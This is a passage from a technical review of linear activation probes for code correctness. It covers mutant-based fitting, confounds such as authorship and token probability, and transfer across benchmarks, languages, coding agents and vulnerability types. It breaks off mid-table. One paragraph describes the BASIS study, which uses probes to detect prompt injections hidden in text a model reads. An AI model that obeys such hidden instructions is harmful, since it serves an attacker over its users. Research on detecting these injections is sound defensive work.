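The activations clearly contain a signal that distinguishes a program from its mutant, and the signal carries over to tasks outside the probe's training data. Using every mutant instead of one per task raises accuracy on new pairs from 83.3% to 85.9% on BigCodeBench and from 71.6% to 78.4% on HumanEval. But using every mutant has almost no effect on the choice among four candidates, nor does replacing the mean difference with principal component analysis.

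A shortage of data probably did not cause the poor BigCodeBench result. The single-fault direction was fitted on more than twice as many pairs as the failing-attempt direction, which had about 46.

Layer choice explains part of the gap. The layer that best separates programs from their mutants may not be the best for comparing independent solutions. When Ribeiro and colleagues chose the layer using BigCodeBench's own candidates, the single-fault direction's score rose from 19.6% to 32.9%, closing 13.3 points of its 37.1-point gap with the failing-attempt direction. On HumanEval, the same change added only one point.

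Even those 13 points may not reflect a recovered fault signal, because choosing the layer on BigCodeBench's candidates favours any layer where the single-fault direction happens to align with authorship. The 36.8% upper bound has the same weakness and also uses the test labels.

### A fault, or an edit that looks odd

The probe scores one program at a time, without the reference solution for comparison, so any evidence of the fault must come from the mutant and the task. Sometimes this evidence is a mismatch with the task, such as summing the wrong positions of a list. But many mutants would look wrong even to someone who had not read the task. An `if True` condition is strange in any program, and so is a function that does a long calculation and returns `None`. Deleting a statement can leave a later line using an undefined variable.

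Ribeiro and colleagues argue that 83.3% accuracy on new pairs rules out malformed mutants, because degenerate programs would not provide a consistent signal for fitting a direction. But malformed mutants seem more likely to raise accuracy than to lower it. If a third of the mutants had the same visible defect, they would be easier to separate from working programs, and a direction fitted on some of them would work well on the rest. The result shows that the mutants share something, which could be a fault or an odd-looking line.

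A direction that tracked the probability a model assigns to a program's text would do well on single-fault pairs, because inserting a fault by rule usually lowers that probability. It would do badly at choosing among BigCodeBench's candidates, because the models assign lower probability to the reference solutions there than to the failing programs. The next table compares the token-probability figures from Ribeiro and Devanbu with the 2026 results for single-fault directions fitted and tested on the same benchmark. Both columns give the percentage of tasks in which the method chose the reference solution from four candidates.

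| Benchmark and model | Token probability | Single-fault direction |
|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | | |
| Mistral | 5.7 | 17.5 |
| Qwen | 5.0 | 18.3 |
| CodeLlama | 4.8 | 20.1 |
| OpenCoder | 6.4 | 22.7 |
| HumanEval | | |
| Mistral | 21.3 | 39.3 |
| Qwen | 36.8 | 60.7 |
| CodeLlama | 21.3 | 37.8 |
| OpenCoder | 36.5 | 52.5 |

The two columns rise and fall together. Where the models assign the reference solution a very low probability, the single-fault direction also tends not to select it, though the effect is weaker. On HumanEval, Qwen and OpenCoder assign the reference solution a higher probability than the other two models do, and their single-fault directions select it most often. Eight numbers from four models are too few to establish the cause, and these two models may just represent Python better than the others. Still, a mixture of a fault signal and an expectedness signal would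 produce this pattern and explain how accuracy can fall below chance.

Suppose the single-fault direction is $v=\alpha a+\gamma c$, where $a$ reflects faults, $c$ reflects how expected the text is, and the two are unit vectors at right angles. In single-fault pairs the reference solution is ahead by $\alpha$ along $a$ and by $\gamma$ along $c$. Among BigCodeBench's candidates it is ahead by some amount $\alpha'$ along $a$ but behind by $\delta$ along $c$. Its average lead in score is then

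$$\frac{\alpha\alpha'-\gamma\delta}{\sqrt{\alpha^2+\gamma^2}},$$

which is negative whenever $\gamma\delta>\alpha\alpha'$. A direction with a real fault component could therefore avoid the correct program simply because that program is written in an unexpected way.

Expectedness can't fully explain the HumanEval results, though. Ranking programs by token probability under Mistral and CodeLlama selects the reference solution less often than chance, yet the single-fault directions from these models select it in 38% to 39% of tasks. These directions could not have learned to detect authorship, because both programs in a fitting pair have the same author apart from one edit. This is some of the better evidence that a probe can learn a fault signal that transfers to independent programs.

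Ribeiro and colleagues did not test an obvious baseline, token probability, on the single-fault pairs, because the earlier paper had already found that the probes did better than it. But that comparison used failing attempts. In mutants, the edit is often the least likely token in the program, so token probability might do as well as the probe.

### Fault and form in a two-by-two design

A fairly cheap experiment could separate the fault from the edit. Like the HumanEval/121 example, it needs four versions of each program: the reference solution, its mutant, and a rewrite of each that leaves the behaviour unchanged. The fault effect is how much the score drops when the fault is present, averaged over the two forms:

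$$F=\tfrac12\big[(s_{\text{correct, original}}-s_{\text{faulty, original}})+(s_{\text{correct, rewritten}}-s_{\text{faulty, rewritten}})\big].$$

The form effect $G$ is how much the score drops when the program is rewritten, averaged over correct and faulty versions:

$$G=\tfrac12\big[(s_{\text{correct, original}}-s_{\text{correct, rewritten}})+(s_{\text{faulty, original}}-s_{\text{faulty, rewritten}})\big].$$

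The scores below are invented. They describe two imaginary probes, A and B, which agree on three of the four versions.

| Invented scores | Original form | Rewritten form |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 2.0 for both probes | 1.6 for probe A, 0.5 for probe B |
| Fault | 0.8 for both probes | 0.6 for both probes |

Probe A responds mainly to the fault. The fault lowers its score by $2.0-0.8=1.2$ in the original form and by $1.6-0.6=1.0$ in the rewritten form, so $F=1.1$. Rewriting the program lowers the score by 0.4 without the fault and by 0.2 with it, so $G=0.3$.

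For probe B, the fault lowers the score by 1.2 in the original form but raises it by 0.1 in the rewritten form, which gives $F=0.55$. Rewriting lowers the score by 1.5 without the fault and by 0.2 with it, so $G=0.85$. These averages understate how bad the probe is, because it gives a high score to the unaltered reference solution and a low score to every altered version, whether or not the alteration does any harm. It would pass any test on ordinary single-fault pairs but would reject working programs in practice.

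Ribeiro and colleagues' data can't distinguish between these two probes. They describe rewriting the mutants but not the correct programs, so their dataset lacks rewritten correct programs, the only version on which A and B disagree. Adding the rewrites hardly changed the direction's performance, and they conclude from this that the direction does not seem to depend on surface features. But every rewritten program in their fitting data is faulty, so a mean-difference direction would, if anything, come to associate the rewriting model's style with bugs. The rewrites were also a minority of the faulty programs, about a third if every mutated task supplied one mutant and every task with a valid rewrite supplied one of those as well.

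The missing programs should be easy to produce by having the same model rewrite the reference solutions and keeping the rewrites that pass the tests. The mutants that passed the tests, which Ribeiro and colleagues discarded, would be another useful control. Many of them will contain harmless edits made by the same rules as the harmful ones. Someone would have to check them first, because a benchmark's tests can miss a real bug. If the direction gives the harmless mutants high scores, it is not just detecting the edit.

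### How much mutants resemble real mistakes

The usual defence of mutants is the competent programmer hypothesis, which *FLIMs* (2025), a paper on locating faults with mutants, describes as the assumption that programmers write code syntactically close to the correct version. If this holds, a small edit is a fair stand-in for a real bug. But the hypothesis is about human programmers, and a language model's failing program may be far from the correct one, for example because the model misread the task and wrote a clean solution to a different problem.

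The survey *Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2025) cites a study of seven models in which semantic errors were the largest category. These include misunderstood requirements, faulty logic, hallucinations and wrong input or output formats. *Towards Understanding the Characteristics of Code Generation Errors* (2024) classified 557 errors made by six models on HumanEval and found that the mix of errors differed between models. A single set of mutation operators in fixed proportions is therefore unlikely to match every model's errors.

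Mutants probably suit HumanEval better than BigCodeBench. HumanEval tasks are short exercises in loops, conditions and arithmetic, where a wrong operator or boundary is a natural mistake. A BigCodeBench program can also fail because it calls the wrong library function or misunderstands what a function returns. None of the 20 operators replaces one library call with another. This could explain why the single-fault direction comes close to the failing-attempt direction on HumanEval but falls far behind it on BigCodeBench.

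Small arithmetic faults do occur in real software. *PROBE* (2026) tested ten models on finding bugs in whole code repositories and compared their findings with the bugs that maintainers had fixed. The best model found only 20.8% of those, but a panel of language-model judges confirmed most of the other findings as real bugs. The models' findings leaned towards local faults such as wrong arithmetic or comparisons, while maintainers more often fixed incomplete input handling and errors in the interface that other programs use. Deleting a statement or removing a condition can imitate missing input handling, but most of the 20 operators produce local faults.

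The difference between injected and real bugs appeared in early probing work on code. Troshin and Chirkova (2022), in *Probing Pretrained Models of Source Codes*, fitted linear probes to several small models, including CodeBERT and CodeT5. In one test, they replaced a variable's name in Java functions with another name from the same function. They included a correct example for each wrong one, so guessing would be wrong half the time. The probe on CodeT5-base was wrong in 4.6% of cases.

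For another test, Troshin and Chirkova downloaded real Python submissions to a single problem from the programming contest site Codeforces, 550 that the site had accepted and 384 that gave wrong answers. The probe on CodeT5-base misclassified 22.8% of them, compared with 41% for calling every submission correct. But a classifier that only counted the tokens in each program did nearly as well as the probe, and so did a probe on BERT, a model trained on ordinary text rather than code. In their readability test, too, all the models scored close to the token-counting baseline.

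The two bug tests differed in more than realism. The probe for swapped variables read the activations of the suspect variable itself, so it was given the location of the possible fault. The probe for contest submissions read an average over the whole program, which weakens the signal from a small fault. A swapped variable also often clashes with the code around it, while a wrong answer to a contest problem can be coherent code. CodeGPT2, which processes only the code to the left of each token, did worse at detecting swapped variables, and Troshin and Chirkova suggest that the left context may not be enough to recognise the misuse. The models in the 2026 experiment have the same limit at the variable itself, though the activations at the last token of the program can draw on all the code before it.

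More realistic pairs are possible. Kassem, Ribeiro and Nadi, who all co-wrote the August 2026 paper, had a language model insert one semantic error into each of a set of benchmark solutions and released 1,217 labelled pairs. Ribeiro and colleagues preferred fixed rules because some labels are wrong when a model inserts the errors. *Tricky²* (2026) also uses models to insert bugs. It says that naturally occurring model faults would be more realistic but that collecting them at scale is infeasible, partly because there is so little information about which code a model wrote.

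*SemGuard* (2025) instead uses pairs of programs written by people. Each pair consists of a wrong submission and a correct one by the same user, and the dataset excludes programs that failed only because of syntax or runtime errors. Where the two programs differ in several lines, a language model marks the faulty line. The dataset was meant for training a separate program that checks code as a model writes it, but it would suit a probe well because the programs in each pair share an author and much of their text, and the bug is one that a person made. The correct version may still be tidier, because the user has revised it.

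### The other direction may not be reading the fault either

The failing-attempt direction's 56.7%, against which the single-fault direction has been judged so far, is a doubtful standard because a probe can score well on the four-way test by detecting who wrote each program. The failing-attempt direction's 37-point advantage therefore doesn't necessarily mean that it is better at detecting bugs.

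Ribeiro and colleagues could have tested this directly by scoring the mutants with the failing-attempt direction. They had both the direction and the pairs but did not run the test, and its result is the most useful one missing from their paper. The test would be particularly informative on BigCodeBench. If the failing-attempt direction associates unexpected text with reference solutions, it should tend to score mutants *above* the programs they came from, and its accuracy should drop below 50%. If it detects faults, it should score the mutants lower, even though the edit has made the text more unexpected.

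Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) provide related evidence in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*. They tested several predictors on Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, each of which wrote ten programs per problem and then judged its own programs. One predictor used Ribeiro and Devanbu's method and prompt, but was fitted on pairs of one passing and one failing program written by the same model. They also measured each predictor's pairwise accuracy, which is how well it ranks programs written for the same problem, from 0 to 1.

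With predictors fitted on one programming language and tested on another, every method scored between 0.58 and 0.64 on this measure for both models. For comparison, picking the reference solution out of four candidates in 56.7% of tasks requires a pairwise accuracy of roughly 75% to 80%. The change of language makes the test harder. Without it, the trained methods reached 0.69 to 0.78 on gpt-oss-20b, but a probe reading the last token of the code still reached only 0.62 on Qwen3-Coder-30B. When the same model has written all the candidates, the advantage of a probe fitted on whole programs can be quite small.

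Of the three explanations, unrealistic mutants best account for the difference between the two benchmarks, but they don't by themselves explain a score below chance. To score below chance, the single-fault direction must be responding to something that counts against the reference solutions, and their unusual style is a good candidate. Authorship could also be raising the failing-attempt direction's score on the same tasks. The gap between 19.6% and 56.7% would then be partly a product of the test, because the reference solutions' style would lower one score and raise the other. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that telling a program from its mutant and judging an independent program are not the same property. That describes the scores fairly, but it doesn't establish whether either direction depends mainly on the fault.

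### Keeping the program and changing the task

The two-by-two design still has to alter the program, and any alteration may introduce differences other than the fault. Changing the task instead of the program avoids this. If program $p_1$ solves only task $t_1$ and program $p_2$ solves only task $t_2$, pairing each program with both tasks makes it correct once and incorrect once without changing its code.

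Suppose a probe's score is the sum of three parts: an amount $m$ if the program solves the task, an amount $q(p)$ that depends only on the program, and an amount $d(t)$ that depends only on the task. Style, length, authorship and odd-looking lines all belong to $q$, and the difficulty of the task belongs to $d$. Comparing the two programs under each task and subtracting gives

$$\big[s(t_1,p_1)-s(t_1,p_2)\big]-\big[s(t_2,p_1)-s(t_2,p_2)\big]=2m.$$

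Everything in $q$ and $d$ cancels, so a probe of general program quality scores zero here, provided the model's representation of quality doesn't change with the task. This holds no matter how well the probe does on an ordinary benchmark.

No study appears to have trained probes on programs that differ by a single fault, although suitable material exists. *Success is in the Details* (2025) used language models to alter easy problems from the programming practice site LeetCode so that a small change in wording calls for a quite different solution. One example is the difference between swapping any two characters and swapping two adjacent ones. Human annotators checked the altered problems, which were meant to work with the original test cases. The paper examined whether models account for such details when writing code, but the same problems could be used to test whether a probe detects them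 when scoring code.

Some single-fault pairs could also be used for this test. A mutant that adds 6 where the original adds 5 is a correct solution to a different task, which would be easy to write. But a mutant that uses a variable it has deleted solves no sensible task, so the test would cover only part of the 2026 dataset.

Familiar benchmarks would add another difficulty, because a model may have seen a HumanEval task together with its reference solution during training. Recognising that combination could raise $s(t_1,p_1)$ without affecting the other three scores. The increase depends on the program and the task together, so it doesn't cancel. Using two new tasks, each with a new solution, would avoid the problem.

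## Applying a probe to new tasks and benchmarks

A bug probe is most useful on programs that nobody has tested yet, and these will often come from tasks unlike the ones used to fit it. Ribeiro and colleagues repeated their experiment under 576 combinations of settings, including the choice of fitting data, to see how much the signal depended on them. On HumanEval, fitting the probe on tasks from outside the benchmark lowered accuracy by 7 to 8 percentage points on average. On BigCodeBench, accuracy fell by 17 to 30 points, which brought the average down to chance.

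### The 576 configurations

The sweep covers two ways of building the direction (principal component analysis and the mean difference), two read-out locations (the last token and the average over the response), three framings for fitting, two framings for testing, three sources of fitting pairs, two test benchmarks and four models. This gives $2\times2\times3\times2\times3\times2\times4=576$ combinations.

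The program pairs used to fit the probes come from the test benchmark itself, MBPP+ and the synthetic set. The synthetic set is the only source in which the same model wrote both programs in a pair.

When the fitting pairs come from the test benchmark, Ribeiro and colleagues average results over ten folds (splits of the benchmark's tasks), as in the 2025 study, so that the result depends less on which tasks are used for fitting. For the other two sources, they use a nested scheme with four inner and ten outer folds and always test on the target benchmark.

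The figures in the table are mean selection accuracies in per cent; random guessing would score 25%. The last column uses whichever layer did best on the test data, so its figures are upper bounds.

| Tested on | Fitted on | Both methods | Mean difference only | Mean difference, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | BigCodeBench | 52 | 56.7 | 61.6 |
| BigCodeBench | MBPP+ | 35 | 35.2 | 49.2 |
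| BigCodeBench | Synthetic set | 22 | 21.5 | 40.5 |
| HumanEval | HumanEval | 50 | 52.8 | 61.7 |
| HumanEval | MBPP+ | 43 | 44.4 | 57.7 |
| HumanEval | Synthetic set | 42 | 42.6 | 53.3 |

### How much each choice matters

Ribeiro and colleagues compare the choices with eta squared, the share of the variance in accuracy that goes with a given choice. To compute it for the construction method, for example, one groups the results by method and measures how far the group averages $\bar y_g$ lie from the overall average $\bar y$:

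$$\eta^2=\frac{\sum_g n_g(\bar y_g-\bar y)^2}{\sum_i(y_i-\bar y)^2},$$

where $n_g$ is the number of results in group $g$ and $y_i$ is a single result. If every method had the same average, the share would be zero. Combinations of choices have shares too, because the effect of one choice can depend on another.

The read-out location matters mainly in combination with the benchmark, because the better location reverses between benchmarks. Among directions fitted and tested on the same benchmark, location accounts for less than 1% of the variance by itself but 12% in combination with the benchmark. With a mean-difference direction and neutral framing throughout, averaging over the response gives 71% to 77% on BigCodeBench, and the last token gives 48% to 54%. On HumanEval, the last token gives 65% to 75%, and averaging gives 50% to 64%.

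Authorship could explain the BigCodeBench half of this reversal, because averaging preserves traces of style. It may also be that a BigCodeBench program has several library calls that could go wrong, and evidence about the early ones fades before the last token. Comparing the two locations on programs by a single author would help distinguish these explanations.

The mean difference beats principal component analysis on both benchmarks, and this is the only construction choice for which the better option never changes. But this result also comes from directions fitted and tested on the same benchmark. Based on the averages in the table, the mean difference leads on BigCodeBench by roughly 9 points when the directions are fitted on BigCodeBench, but by almost nothing when they are fitted on MBPP+ or the synthetic set. This is probably because the mean difference also keeps differences that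 exist only in BigCodeBench.

Other choices have to be compatible with each other. The combination of fitting and testing framings accounts for the largest share on BigCodeBench, 26%. The model accounts for 51% on HumanEval, where accuracy averaged over the construction settings ranges from 42% for Mistral to 62% for Qwen.

Ribeiro and colleagues sort all the choices into three groups. On BigCodeBench, the fitting data accounts for 75% of the variance, the construction of the direction for 16% and the model for 9%. On HumanEval, the shares are 18%, 42% and 40%. The contrast comes from the averages in the table, where the variance among 52, 35 and 22 is about 151 squared percentage points, compared with about 13 for 50, 43 and 42.

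These shares depend on which options are in the sweep. Without the synthetic set, the variance among the BigCodeBench averages would fall by about half, to 72. The 75% therefore applies to these particular options and does not mean that the data determines three quarters of a probe's accuracy.

### What a fall to chance means

On BigCodeBench, directions fitted on the synthetic set average 22%, close to the 25% expected from random picks, but individual scores range from 9.5% to 36%. One of the lowest scores comes from Qwen, with a mean-difference direction read at the last token, fitted under the function framing and tested under the concept framing. Each test covers about 366 tasks, so random picks would have a standard deviation of 2.3 points, and 9.5% is too far below 25% to be chance. This direction systematically ranks the reference solution below other candidates. On HumanEval, a direction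 with the same settings and fitting data picks the reference solution 62.9% of the time.

Probes fitted on MBPP+ also score much higher on HumanEval than on BigCodeBench. With a mean-difference direction, the last token and neutral framing, Qwen scores 79.1% on HumanEval when the probe is fitted on MBPP+ and 74.5% when it is fitted on HumanEval itself. OpenCoder also does better with the MBPP+ pairs (71.0% against 65.4%), but Mistral does worse (55.1% against 64.6%). On BigCodeBench, the same method scores only 19% to 23% across all four models.

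The fitted direction evidently depends on both the model and the fitting pairs. If each model had a single correctness direction and the fitting procedure recovered it, the choice of source should matter much less than it does. But a failed transfer does not prove that the model lacks a general representation of correctness. The fitted direction may contain a general component that larger, source-specific components outweigh on the new benchmark. The general representation could also be nonlinear or present at a different layer.

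The correct answer in this test is always the reference solution, so a probe could score well by detecting authorship rather than correctness. On BigCodeBench, accuracy is highest when the fitting pairs contain that benchmark's own differences between reference and model-written code, lower when they contain MBPP+'s, and lowest with the synthetic set, which has none. Some of the fall from 52% to 22% may therefore come from losing an authorship cue rather than a bug signal. Authorship seems to matter less on HumanEval, where MBPP+ and the synthetic set give almost the same average.

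A successful transfer can mislead for the same reason. A probe could transfer well from MBPP+ to HumanEval because both have reference solutions in a similar style. In the 2025 ranking experiment, where one model had written all the candidates, probes fitted on MBPP+ did much worse than random choice on HumanEval. Those probes used principal component analysis and a different pair of framings, so their results are only loosely comparable with Qwen's 79.1%.

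### A wrong layer or a wrong direction

A low score after transfer can mean that no layer has a suitable direction, or that one exists at a layer other than those chosen.

The best-layer column helps separate the effect of layer choice from the quality of the direction. On BigCodeBench, the mean-difference direction from MBPP+ trails the one from BigCodeBench by 21.5 points at the chosen layers and by 12.4 points at the best layers. For the direction from the synthetic set, the gap shrinks from 35.2 to 21.1 points. Using the best layers therefore removes about 40% of each gap, and the rest reflects a worse direction. On HumanEval, the gap shrinks from 8.4 to 4.0 points for MBPP+ but only from 10.2 to 8.4 points for the synthetic set.

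Choosing the best of many layers on the test data also favors layers that scored well by chance. If some thirty layers were all uninformative and independent, the best would still score about 30% on 366 tasks. The 40.5% for the synthetic set is well above that, so at least some of its directions at other layers carry information about which program is the reference solution. As at the chosen layer, it is unclear whether that information concerns faults or authorship.

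Choosing the layer on a few labelled tasks from the new benchmark and testing on the rest would give a fairer estimate. Ribeiro and colleagues did this for single-fault directions and recovered much of the loss on BigCodeBench, but they do not report it for MBPP+ or the synthetic set. Using a probe this way would also require some tested programs from each new setting.

### Other benchmarks and programming languages

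Two related projects transferred probes between BigCodeBench and LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. In both, the probe read the activations of the model that had written all the programs, so it could not score well by telling reference code from model-written code. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, a master's thesis, used probes made of many small decision trees, which can also pick up nonlinear patterns. Campos and colleagues, one of whom wrote the thesis, used linear probes and compared them with the probability a model gives to "Yes" when asked whether the program is correct. The figures are AUCs pooled over tasks.

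| Predictor and model | LiveCodeBench, fitted there | LiveCodeBench, fitted on BigCodeBench | BigCodeBench, fitted there | BigCodeBench, fitted on LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees, Qwen3-Coder | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Decision trees, gpt-oss-20b | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Decision trees, Nemotron-3-Nano | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Decision trees, Olmo 3.1 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
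| Linear probe, Qwen3-Coder | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Linear probe, gpt-oss-20b | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Probability of "Yes", Qwen3-Coder | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Probability of "Yes", gpt-oss-20b | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

Every transferred probe scores above 0.5. The losses from transfer look smaller on BigCodeBench partly because even probes fitted on it do poorly. The model's probability of answering "Yes" needs labelled programs only to set its scale, and on LiveCodeBench it beats the transferred linear probe by 0.12 for Qwen3-Coder and 0.03 for gpt-oss-20b. Anyone without labelled programs from the new benchmark might do better by asking the model than by transferring a probe.

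For Qwen3-Coder, probes transferred from BigCodeBench to LiveCodeBench score 0.82 in the thesis and 0.70 in the later paper by Campos and colleagues. The thesis reports the best of six choices of token position for each transfer, which favours its probes in the same way as reporting the best layer. Its probes were also trained on thousands of programs, while Campos and colleagues trained theirs on 512 of each label and read the activation after a question about correctness. Any of these differences could explain the gap in scores.

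The prompt's format matters too. BigCodeBench tasks come in two versions, a short one and one whose prompts resemble LiveCodeBench's. In the thesis, fitting the probe on the second version instead of the first raised the AUC on LiveCodeBench from 0.78 to 0.84 for Nemotron and from 0.74 to 0.81 for Olmo, but made almost no difference for the other two models.

Campos and colleagues tested probes across programming languages while keeping the kind of task fixed. Using 454 LiveCodeBench problems in Python, C++ and Java, they fitted probes on programs in one language and tested them on another. No problem used for fitting in one language appeared in the test set of another. The linear probe's pooled AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.79 for Qwen3-Coder and from 0.86 to 0.69 for gpt-oss-20b. The AUC for a direction from principal component analysis fell by only 0.01 for Qwen3-Coder (0.81 to 0.80) but by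 0.09 for gpt-oss-20b.

Much of the signal that carries over between programming languages is about the problem rather than the program. For Qwen3-Coder, a probe that Campos and colleagues fitted on the last token of the prompt, before any code existed, reached 0.76 across languages, compared with 0.80 for a probe on the last token of the code. The code probe ranked programs for the same problem about equally poorly within a language and across languages. For gpt-oss-20b, pairwise accuracy dropped from 78% to 62% in a new language, losing most of the probe's advantage over guessing.

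They also tried restricting the probe to a six-dimensional part of the activation that controls the model's own yes-or-no verdict, hoping it would transfer better. Across languages, the score rose from 0.79 to 0.81 for Qwen3-Coder but fell from 0.69 to 0.67 for gpt-oss-20b, so the restriction did not help consistently.

A direction fitted on one language model cannot simply be reused on another, because each model has its own activation space, though the fitting procedure can be. The large differences between models on HumanEval suggest caution about single-model results, such as those of *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, which leaves replication on other models to future work.

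### Probes on coding agents

In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) studied models that work on a whole code repository over dozens of steps, reading files, editing code and running tests. They collected 22,714 runs by Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2 on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and the 731 tasks of SWE-bench Pro, two benchmarks of real software problems. They tested the code after each edit and used the result to label all the model's tokens until the next edit. They fitted linear probes at five layers.

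For predicting whether the current version passes its tests, the best layers give these AUCs:

| Model | Verified, fitted there | Verified, fitted on Pro | Pro, fitted there | Pro, fitted on Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Laguna-XS.2 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.65 |

Layer choice is not a serious problem here, because using the layer that did best on the source benchmark would lower the transferred AUC by at most 0.003. This may be because the same agent does similar tasks in both benchmarks, while HumanEval and BigCodeBench differ more from each other. With only five layers, there are also fewer chances to choose badly.

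However, the agent's context contains the results of any tests it has run, so a probe could do well by detecting whether those tests passed or failed. That cue would transfer easily between benchmarks. The AUCs also pool tasks of different difficulty. Evaluating the probe only at tokens between an edit and the next test run, and comparing versions of the same repository, would make it easier to tell whether the activations reflect the fault.

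Another of their probes, which predicts whether the edited code parses or compiles, transfers poorly between benchmarks. It reaches 0.78 for Laguna on SWE-bench Pro, but the probe fitted there scores at most 0.55 on Verified, and fitting on Verified and testing on Pro gives only 0.53. Silva and colleagues attribute the poor transfer to the benchmarks' different failure rates. Over 92% of versions parse on Verified, compared with 52% to 57% on Pro.

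Different failure rates don't by themselves lower an AUC, though. The probe may have partly learned which of Pro's several programming languages have higher failure rates. Its AUC is already 0.76 at the first layer, where the correctness probe has only 0.59, so a simple cue in the text may be enough. On Verified, where the code is mostly Python, a language cue would help little.

### Fitting on several sources at once

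If each source adds its own confound, fitting on several sources together might cancel some of them. Suppose source $k$ gives a direction $v_k=\alpha a+\beta b_k$, where $a$ reflects faults and $b_k$ reflects a confound found only in that source. If $a$ and all the $b_k$ are unit vectors at right angles to one another, averaging the directions from $K$ sources gives

$$\bar v=\alpha a+\frac{\beta}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}b_k.$$

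When $K$ sources are pooled, the fault component keeps its length $\alpha$, while the combined confounds shrink to length $\beta/\sqrt K$. With $\beta=3\alpha$, the cosine between the fitted direction and $a$ rises from 0.32 for one source to 0.71 for nine. A confound common to all sources would not shrink. Pooling HumanEval, BigCodeBench and MBPP+ would therefore do little to reduce the authorship confound, since all three pair reference solutions with model-written failures.

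No study of code-correctness probes appears to have compared training on pooled sources with training on a single source of the same size. The nearest test is in *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, which divides BigCodeBench into seven domains, such as cryptography and networking, according to the libraries each task uses. For each domain, it trains probes on all tasks outside the domain and tests them on the tasks inside it. The average AUC was 0.01 to 0.02 lower than on ordinary held-out tasks for three models and 0.02 higher for Nemotron.

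These losses are much smaller than those from changing benchmarks. But the domains share a prompt format and authors, and even on domains included in training, the AUC was only 0.64 to 0.73. The experiment also had no probe trained on just one domain for comparison, so it can't show whether variety in the training data helped. A direct test would train one probe on pairs from several benchmarks and another on the same number of pairs from one of them, then compare both on a benchmark that neither was trained on.

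## Applying a probe to kinds of fault it was not trained on

Moving a probe to a new benchmark changes the faults, but also the tasks, the prompts and often who wrote the programs. A narrower test changes the type of fault and as little else as possible. In such a test, a probe that has learned only a few types should drop to about chance. Nearly all the evidence comes from security flaws, because these have type labels from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software weaknesses. Wiryadi (2026), in *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, trained probes on four CWE types and tested them on others. The probes correctly ranked the vulnerable version of a function as riskier than its repaired version in 61% to 67% of cases. They had learned something that applies to the new types, but it could be how repaired code looks rather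 than the flaw itself.

### A matrix of fault types

In a leave-one-type-out test, researchers fit a probe on every type of fault except one and test it on the type they left out. For more detail, they can fit a separate probe on each type and test each probe on every type, which gives a square matrix of accuracies. The entry $A_{ij}$ is the accuracy of the probe fitted on type $i$ on programs with faults of type $j$. The diagonal entries give each probe's accuracy on new programs with the type of fault it was fitted on.

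If only the diagonal entries are high, each probe detects little beyond the fault type it was trained on. Clusters of high entries mean that some types share a cue, which could be a similar code construct or a similar way of fixing the fault. A uniformly high matrix means that all the types share a cue, which could be faultiness in general but could equally be a confound that runs through the whole dataset.

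*BASIS* (2026) tests probes on prompt injections rather than code faults. Prompt injections are instructions that an attacker hides in the text a model reads. For six types of injection, all 36 combinations of training and test type reached an AUC of 1.000. Since every type adds an instruction to otherwise clean text, a probe that detected any added instruction would get the same result. On unfamiliar types, the probes' probabilities were less accurate than those of a probe trained on all six, so a threshold chosen on one type may not work on another, even when the ranking is perfect.

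A low entry may also mean that the test type is hard for any method. *An Empirical Evaluation of Locally Deployed LLMs for Bug Detection in Python* (2026) found that two models, when asked directly, were right on about 60% of bugs involving checks for a missing value, but only 22% and 17% of bugs with several interacting parts. Each entry is therefore best compared with the diagonal entry for the same test type.

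The angle between directions helps explain the entries. Let $v_i$ and $v_j$ be the mean-difference directions for two types, with an angle $\theta_{ij}$ between them. Along $v_i$, the average gap between correct and faulty programs of type $j$ is

$$\frac{v_i\cdot v_j}{\|v_i\|}=\|v_j\|\cos\theta_{ij}.$$

Along its own direction the gap would be $\|v_j\|$, so the cosine is the share of the gap that survives the change of type. If the gaps of individual pairs are normally distributed with the same standard deviation $s$ along both directions, the pairwise accuracy is

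$$A_{ij}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\|v_j\|\cos\theta_{ij}}{s}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose a direction ranks 88% of pairs of its own type correctly. Another type's direction with a cosine of 0.5 would rank 72% of them correctly, and one with a cosine of 0.1 only 55%. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions usually have cosines within about 0.03 of zero, so a cosine of 0.1 can be more than a coincidence and still be almost useless to a probe.

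Directions fitted on few pairs also contain noise, which widens the angle between them. Fitting two directions for the same type of fault, each on a separate half of its data, and measuring the angle between them would help estimate how much of an angle is due to noise.

### Four types in training, other types in the test

Wiryadi used five open-weight models with 7 to 33 billion parameters. The training pairs came from SVEN, a dataset of vulnerable functions and their fixed versions. They covered the four vulnerability types with enough Python examples: path traversal, operating-system command injection, cross-site scripting and SQL injection. In all four, untrusted input reaches a sensitive operation, such as opening a file or querying a database.

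For each model, Wiryadi chose the layer, token pooling method and regularisation strength by cross-validation. All functions from one project stayed on the same side of every split, so that near-copies could not help the probe. On 152 held-out SVEN functions, the probes reached an AUC of 0.77 to 0.85 and an accuracy of 72% to 77%. The models' own yes-or-no answers were right for 49% to 52% of the functions.

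The test on new fault types used PatchEval, a benchmark of disclosed vulnerabilities in real software. Wiryadi found 234 Python vulnerabilities with no label among the four training types and applied the probes to them without refitting. In 147 cases the patch changes a single function, so Wiryadi compared the probe's scores for that function before and after the patch. For patches that change several functions, Wiryadi averaged the score difference over the matched functions. The win rate is the pairwise accuracy as a percentage, counting each vulnerability as one pair.

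| Model | AUC on held-out SVEN functions | Win rate, familiar types (169) | Win rate, new types (234) | Win rate, new types, one function changed (147) | Best prompt on the same 147 |
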